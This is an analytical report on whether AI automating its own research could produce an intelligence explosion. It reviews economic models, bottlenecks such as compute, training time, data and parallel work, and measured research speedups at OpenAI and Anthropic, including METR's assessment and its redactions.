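Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because AI's capability on a fixed set of computers must have a limit. The size of the speedup depends on how far away that limit is. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to lie just above human level. Humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and the first AI able to automate research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up. Both points suggest that AI would still have much room to improve, though they don't establish how much.

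In 2025, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought combined these uncertainties in a simulation that drew many possible values for the initial speedup from full automation, for r and for the distance to the limit. They estimated about a 60% chance that AI improving its own software would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

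The distance to the limit is the weakest of the three inputs. Davidson interviewed people about how AI could become more efficient than the brain and how large the gains might be, and called the results especially speculative. When a reader objected that the simulation's range was too narrow, Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was far greater and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

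### Before AI does all the research

The r condition applies once AI has taken over all of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do part of the work. It defines self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that AI systems can produce without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

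To find out how strong the loop is, they trace the effects of an improvement through it. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of AI software raises the score by about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling efficiency again takes twice the research effort. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double effective research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

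Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has added only about 9% to research effort since coding agents appeared, based on the productivity gains that engineers at AI companies report. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about half. The loop is then about 60% as strong as it needs to be to feed on itself, though they see ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 60% strength, any gain in software from outside the loop eventually leads to a second gain 60% as large, then a third 36% as large, and so on. Including the original gain, the total is 2.5 times the original. A company could therefore see a lasting speedup of more than twofold without being close to an explosion.

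The comparison between 9% and 15% depends heavily on the assumed pace of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software improves threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort still only triples, each doubling of effort produces about two doublings of software. The threshold then falls from 15% to about 7% a point, which is below the 9%, so the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may be growing faster than assumed, in which case each unit of it produces less and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026, for example, that the share of its research compute spent on internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

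In a METR (2026) note, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The acceleration could also be temporary. AI will probably be better at improving the parts of model training where it can easily check the results, such as the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on chips. If that code now gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, AI can at most double that performance. Progress would accelerate while AI worked through improvements like these and then slow down, unless AI had become good at the harder parts by then. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and a company in the middle of one could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

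The acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI rapidly getting better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while its other abilities improve at the old rate. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that are useful for AI research, but most of AI's effect on the economy depends on its other abilities, which may require data that better algorithms can't supply.

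### Chips and money

In practice, hardware won't stay fixed. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI improves chip technology, and AI helps to produce more chips. The last two are slower, but they give the AI systems doing the research more computing power to run on.

Historically, each doubling of total spending on hardware research has halved the price of computing about seven times, according to Forethought, or about five times for the type of chip used in AI. Both figures may be somewhat too high. They correspond to an r of 7 and 5, but they aren't directly comparable with the software estimates because they include all spending, including equipment, while the software estimates include only researchers. Chan and colleagues note that counting all inputs gives a higher r.

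Revenue creates another feedback loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly already happening inside AI companies, though much of the spending is funded by investors who expect future returns. The effect on the wider economy is harder to find. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

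In the model, the strengths of the loops add up, so the software loop doesn't have to reach the threshold alone. If it has 60% of the necessary strength, the economic loops have to supply the other 40%, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate what happens if AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Their simple model, calibrated to recent trends in AI, reaches a singularity, the point where growth would become infinite, within six years. Tasks that still need humans slow growth, but they don't prevent the singularity if AI automates them quickly enough.

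## Compute, training time and other limits on the loop

An r above 1 makes progress accelerate only if research needs nothing except researchers. AI research also needs computing power for experiments, time to train each model, data to train it on and, for now, people. Any of these could become the bottleneck once AI labour is plentiful. The estimate that progress would become ten times faster about 17 months after full automation assumes that none of them does.

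### Compute for experiments

A company with a hundred times as many researchers but no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. How much faster it would progress depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher.

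The standard formula for research effort with two inputs is

(γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour, both relative to today. γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function. The table shows what happens if labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed, with equal weights on labour and computing power.

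| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Most that any amount of labour could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | No limit |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50.5 | No limit |

If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing compute, for example by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, scarce compute limits how much research effort can grow, though the limit can be high. At σ = 0.5, effort can at most double, while at 0.9 it could in principle grow about 500-fold.

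Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, from 2014 to 2024, each cover one company in one year and include estimates of its staff, wages, computing prices and research compute. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages made up a shrinking share of their research costs. Companies do this when one input easily replaces another, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, with equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 35-fold.

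The answer reverses if researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the largest models. If a company's research compute and its largest training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the model that uses the number of full-size experiments instead of raw compute.

The price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with researchers. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

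With σ below 1, software could improve explosively on fixed hardware only if ideas got easier to find as the software improved. In that case, human researchers could make software improve explosively even without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, which especially weakens the second estimate. But according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the results would not change, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both.

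The first estimate also depends on how one calculates the price of computing. One alternative method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, taking it below 1. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

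### Learning more from each experiment

Researchers rarely test an idea at full size. If results from models a thousandth of the size reliably carry over to the largest ones, a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second model, but a fixed advantage doesn't change their conclusion, because it raises the number of useful experiments only once. To keep removing the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. If the number of experiments needed grows in proportion to progress, speeding up research tenfold on the same chips requires experiments a tenth of today's size to be as informative as today's.

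Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve the methods for doing so. AI could also favour approaches that need less compute, or find improvements that need no experiments at all. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable algorithms show their advantage mainly in large training runs, so a researcher who tests only small models could miss them.

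More efficient algorithms alone don't remove the limit that compute puts on experiments. Each experiment needs less compute, but the largest training runs also produce models that are better by the same factor. If experiments have to scale up with those models, a company can run no more of them than before.

### The time one round takes

Even with plenty of compute, an improvement takes time to feed back into research. A company has to train, test and deploy a better model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls this delay the loop's generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. The usual growth equation leaves it out, so in that equation every software gain, however small, speeds up research immediately.

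This omission matters for the prediction that growth approaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the equation gives infinite capability. If the feedback loop's generation time is fixed, only a finite number of rounds of improvement fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are.

Suppose software quality A starts at 1 and each three-month round adds A² to it. Quality goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after 15 months. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A² with time measured in quarters, quality reaches infinity after three months. With fixed rounds, it grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity.

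An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement per round produces an asymptote. If the nth round instead takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however quickly the improvements grow.

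Even a continuous equation has no asymptote if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, although growth is still faster than exponential. Ord writes this case as

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate of A is always the rate at which log A increases, and here it equals log A. Log A therefore grows exponentially, so neither it nor A reaches infinity in finite time. Starting from 10, A would reach 100, then 10,000, then 100 million at equal intervals. If A itself grew exponentially with the same first step, it would reach 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

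Ord suggests that AI research could follow this equation if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed slightly more as their number grew, by learning from the others. In continuous models, this kind of growth falls in a narrow range between exponential growth and growth with an asymptote. If the generation time has a minimum, all growth faster than exponential is of this kind.

The loop probably has a minimum length. AI can redesign the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Better training methods take months to produce results, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI shortened the loop, then grow exponentially at a fast rate once the loop could get no shorter, and finally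 level off as AI approached some limit on its capability.

A minimum generation time rules out infinite capability on a definite date, but it allows the growth rate to keep rising. The argument is a limited objection to forecasts of an explosion, because Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite.

### Training runs of three months

The longest unavoidable wait in the loop is probably the training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If every round needed a full run, a company could complete at most four rounds a year. This alone wouldn't prevent a tenfold speedup. If software now improves threefold a year, progress at ten times that pace would improve it 59,000-fold a year. Each of the four rounds would then have to improve software about 16-fold, which is equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The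 three-month wait becomes a serious obstacle if researchers can't find enough improvements for a gain that large before they see how the latest model turned out.

The company could also train for less time. Cutting a 90-day run to nine days on the same chips reduces training compute by 90%, which lowers capability by about as much as two years of software progress at today's pace would raise it. During a tenfold speedup, the company could recover that loss in about two and a half months, and each round after that would be much shorter.

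A company can keep improving an existing model with additional training or better tools, without training a new one. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way around long training runs. They also note that more efficient training lets a company reach a given level of capability sooner. They have no direct evidence of how far either method could go, or of how much long training runs would slow the loop.

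### Research that has to happen in order

Some research steps can't start until others finish, so adding researchers doesn't always save time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the team, they won't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the factory would help by letting them test many changes at once.

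Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time. In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for using it in parallel.

Doing work in parallel can also take much more compute. Suppose a researcher wants to find the highest of about a thousand settings at which a model still trains properly. The researcher can find it in ten tests, run one after another, by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Testing every setting at once takes a tenth of the time but about a hundred times the compute. A company with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips couldn't use the parallel method for everything.

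Some calculations within a single experiment also have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but Trammell points out that shortening each experiment takes technological advances, such as faster chips. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that some problems in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making are inherently sequential and cannot be split efficiently into parallel parts.

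Coordination is easier for AI systems than for people. New copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AI could bring a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But identical copies tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones, or make each of them more intelligent rather than adding more of them.

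Progress after the jump depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the growth in research effort, the r condition still determines whether progress accelerates. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

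Nobody knows which of these cases applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Researchers could see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how much improving their coordination tools helps.

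### Data

The amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Human experts may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI systems that outperform them. AI research can cope with these shortages better than most fields can, because AI agents can change a piece of code, run it and learn from the result. AI companies also have detailed records of how their own researchers work.

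Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that this is enough. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn from experience, such as choosing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks collecting enough data would take months, and the first attempt to use it would fail. Delays like these could prolong an explosion by several years.

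Davidson expects AI to overcome the data shortage by learning more efficiently. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than a self-driving car has needed, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI that learned as well as a person might need only a little real-world data for each new skill. But learning that efficiently requires a new way of learning, and Reed expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new paradigms. Davidson and Reed therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can discover this new way of learning using the data it already has.

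Money helps only up to a point. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, including simulated environments in which models practise tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds such environments, told Transformer that the shortage of human experts severely limits the work. For example, building an environment that trains models to resist malicious instructions requires specialists in attacking AI systems, and few good ones are available to hire.

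The shortage would be worse outside AI research, which is one reason the acceleration might not spread far beyond it. The game-playing system AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken decades because safety and practical concerns slow each round of learning.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

People could remain the bottleneck if AI can't do some part of their work. By Amdahl's law, the tasks left to humans would limit the overall speed, however fast AI did the rest.

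The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* is more optimistic because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do, and because doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and has unlimited computing power for them, total research output can reach at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the humans would produce alone. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and the calibration uses 0.61. If AI can do half the tasks, the maximum is about six times the human output, and if it can do 90%, the maximum is about 370 times. With a σ of zero, which means that research needs every task in fixed proportions, the maximum would be only two and ten times, as in Amdahl's law.

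To sustain an explosion, AI has to both take over more tasks and become cheaper to run. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks left to humans limit the explosion. Taking over more tasks without becoming cheaper spreads a fixed number of chips across more work. Tadepalli uses the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete to estimate how fast it is taking over tasks.

This gives a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. After allowing for uncertainty, Tadepalli finds an explosion in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The supply of AI labour therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the tasks that are hard to automate. However, the model leaves out compute for experiments and training. It also assumes that the share of tasks left to humans keeps shrinking at a steady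 rate relative to improvements in AI, which could fail if a few tasks are especially hard to automate.

Deciding what to research is the step most likely to limit the loop. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and sceptics often expected this to be harder for AI than carrying out the research. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Weak judgement would also make the compute shortage worse. If one idea in 20 works, a company has to test 20 on average to find a good one. If half the ideas AI chose worked, the company would need only two tests on average, which would take a tenth as much compute.

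### What would stop a tenfold speedup

A shortage of compute for experiments is the limit most likely to keep software progress from ever reaching ten times today's speed. If progress is proportional to research effort, and labour and compute have equal weights, no amount of labour can achieve a tenfold speedup when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is below about 0.77. If software supplies half of today's AI progress, it has to advance 19 times faster for overall progress to run ten times faster, which requires a σ above 0.81. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on both sides of these thresholds. Even with a low σ, these speedups could still be possible if AI learned to get ten or twenty times as much from the same experimental compute.

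Tasks that only humans can do could also prevent a tenfold speedup. In the calibration with a σ of 0.61, they would have to make up more than about 40% of research tasks to do so, but 10% is enough if research needs every task in fixed proportions. Limits on parallel work could keep the speedup below tenfold until researchers found better ways to divide and coordinate the work.

A minimum generation time would prevent a tenfold speedup only if each generation also brought too little improvement. As Ord points out, AI could make a decade of progress every year by moving ten times faster along the path that human researchers would have taken. The minimum rules out only infinite progress in a finite time, so the pace could still keep rising.

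A shortage of data could delay a speedup by keeping AI from learning to do research. It could also end a speedup early, once AI had made the improvements that the available data allow. If those improvements amounted to five years of progress at today's pace, a tenfold speedup would exhaust them in six months.

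## What has been measured inside AI companies

Companies whose researchers use AI all day have records that could settle much of the argument about bottlenecks. The evidence available by late 2026 ranges from how long a programmer takes to finish one task to how fast a whole company's models improve. Measurements of single tasks are the easiest to interpret but are weak evidence about the pace of AI progress. Company-wide measurements track that pace directly, but its causes are much harder to identify.

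### Timing single tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. It decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, because developers left to choose would use it mainly on the tasks it suits. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI made the developers about 20% slower. The developers themselves believed it had made them faster.

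The tools have changed too much since then for the slowdown itself to matter, but the developers' mistake about their own speed still does, because companies rely heavily on what their staff report.

METR started a new experiment in August 2025, with more developers and the latest tools. By February 2026, Becker and colleagues had concluded that its data were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI (METR, 2026).

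Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes four of them four times faster and makes no difference to the rest. All ten then take seven hours instead of ten, a speedup of 1.43. If the developer holds back two of the four faster tasks, METR sees eight tasks that take six and a half hours instead of eight, a speedup of only 1.23.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made their time records hard to interpret. Someone who runs three agents for an hour might log an hour on each of three tasks, and the records would show no gain. METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound for these developers, and expects the selection problem to get worse as AI improves.

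### What agents finish without help

OpenAI has measured how much research its AI agents can do alone. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

In November OpenAI published a second report, which estimated how often agents finish a task without human intervention. For tasks that take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models and delivers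 their answers.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of the speedup these rates could mean. If a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents did 46% of them without taking any human time, the researcher would finish the job 1.85 times as fast. In March the figure would have been 1.3. In practice people have to describe each task, check the result and clean up after failures, so the real gain on such tasks is probably smaller.

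The two months are also hard to compare. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. If the later tasks were harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

OpenAI also counts how much work its agents do, and reports 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and the agents do limited pieces of it.

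Anthropic's best-known figure is an eightfold increase in the code its typical engineer merges each day. The timing suggests that AI caused the increase. According to Anthropic, output per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when the company's AI, Claude, started running code itself instead of suggesting code for an engineer to copy and paste. It rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Claude now writes much of this code while engineers direct and review it. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better models, and Kwa's central estimate of the labour uplift implied by the increase is only about 2.5.

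OpenAI makes a similar distinction by sorting its measures into inputs, process and outputs. Among the outputs, lines of code and numbers of experiments still measure activity, and only OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures whether the models get better. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its activity figures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### What staff report about themselves

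Companies also ask researchers how much faster AI makes them. In one of Anthropic's earlier surveys, the heaviest users of its AI reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a discussion quoted by the forum user wunan, though some readers of the post were doubtful. By October 2026 the figure was about 12, based on informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR gave the poll answers little weight because staff had put little thought into them.

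METR had already criticised a more formal survey. Anthropic used it in a February 2026 risk report to help argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

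Self-reports can therefore mislead in both directions, so a survey that fails to establish a high uplift doesn't rule one out. In the 2025 trial, the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same proportional error would reduce a reported uplift of 12 to 8, which is still very large. But nobody knows whether the error stays in proportion when people estimate such large numbers, or when they use AI for work they would never have attempted without it.

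### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a whole company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

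According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Huamani (2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

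Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They based this judgement on all the evidence they saw, much of which is not public.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

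The interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa points out, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about how to build the scale. An index of this kind has no natural unit. Researchers have to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same results, and assume something about how difficulty is distributed. If that assumption stretches the top of the scale, recent gains look bigger and progress appears to accelerate more. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 with other analysis choices, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

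When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress. Which explanation is right matters because 1.4 would be a modest speedup and 1.9 nearly a doubling.

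Part of the acceleration may have been a return to a normal pace, because Anthropic improved relatively slowly before late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that overfitting, in which a model does better on benchmarks than on similar work elsewhere, could also have raised the estimate.

### One jump or a faster pace

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend Anthropic had fitted to AECI. That trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so the model was roughly five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about one point above the trend, which could mean that Anthropic had made one unusually good model without speeding up its research.

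Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible causes of the jump besides AI doing research. It could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the index. The company might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times as large. A company can bring progress forward this way once, but it can't keep increasing compute at that rate.

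Mowshowitz thinks it is reasonable to conclude from the public models alone that there was a one-off jump, but not once the unreleased models are included. METR had scores for these models and dated each model from the day it became available to most employees. The scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, and adding the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's data also fit a mixture of the two explanations. When dprkay (2026) replotted them in *dprkay's Shortform*, they matched a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. So the internal models make a jump alone unlikely, but they don't establish that the lasting pace has doubled. If 1.63 is right, part of the past year's gain came from the jump and won't recur.

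### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR had Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in it did not cause the acceleration. Compute is the obvious alternative explanation because larger training runs usually produce better models. However, training compute was already growing quickly before October 2025, and steady growth would contribute equally to the periods before and after, so only faster growth could explain a faster pace. METR's conclusion also weakens Todd's suggestion that one oversized training run explains the gains.

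METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It calls this estimate substantially uncertain and says it has no decisive evidence. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed. One said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas with AI's help.

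However, trying more ideas takes more computing power, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't cover the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli's argument that research compute grew in step with labour uplift could therefore still be right. If so, using Greenblatt's exponents for labour and compute, AI accounts for 44 percentage points of METR's 80% and the additional experiments account for the other 36.

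The table combines both uncertainties. AI's share here means its share of the increase in pace. For example, if progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast.

| Estimate of Anthropic's pace | Speedup from all causes | From AI, if its share is 80% | From AI, if its share is 44% |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
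| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Tadepalli's split depends partly on how one assigns credit. Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the extra experiments if AI hadn't made its researchers faster, so one could count the experiments' effect as an indirect result of AI. The distinction matters for predicting future progress because, if half the speedup needs additional chips, a company can't continue it with better AI alone.

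The figures could also understate AI's contribution, because they compare Anthropic with its own past. Ideas get harder to find, so the company's progress might have slowed without AI. The comparison would then miss the help that went into keeping up the old pace.

### What the public can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could tell readers which kinds of evidence were missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

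Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and admitted that readers have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

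Publishing everything might not settle the matter. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure what to make of it. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a reason to have more than one group do this work.

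According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

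In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which involves a doubling in the pace of progress. The estimated speedup was too close to two, and too uncertain, to settle whether they had.

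### The case for a weak feedback loop

Ramez Naam, a science fiction author who correctly predicted the falling cost of solar power, set out a sceptical case in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), less than six weeks before METR's report. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that less than a doubling would be enough.

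Naam argues that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, but calls for better data and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

METR's results weaken the first of these arguments. Anthropic's scores rose somewhat faster than before even by METR's lowest estimate, and nearly twice as fast by its main estimate. If AI were only just compensating for harder problems, the scores would have kept rising at the same pace. But a company can move from one steady rate of progress to a faster one, and with only a year of data it is hard to distinguish that from the start of runaway acceleration.

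The measured speedup can be used to roughly estimate the strength of the loop. If the loop has a share *s* of the strength it needs to sustain itself, it eventually multiplies each outside gain by 1/(1 − *s*). Naam's estimate puts *s* between 10% and 20%, which would make progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times faster. METR's main estimate, with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, gives a speedup of 1.7 and implies an *s* of about 40%. That is above Naam's range but well below the 100% needed for an explosion.

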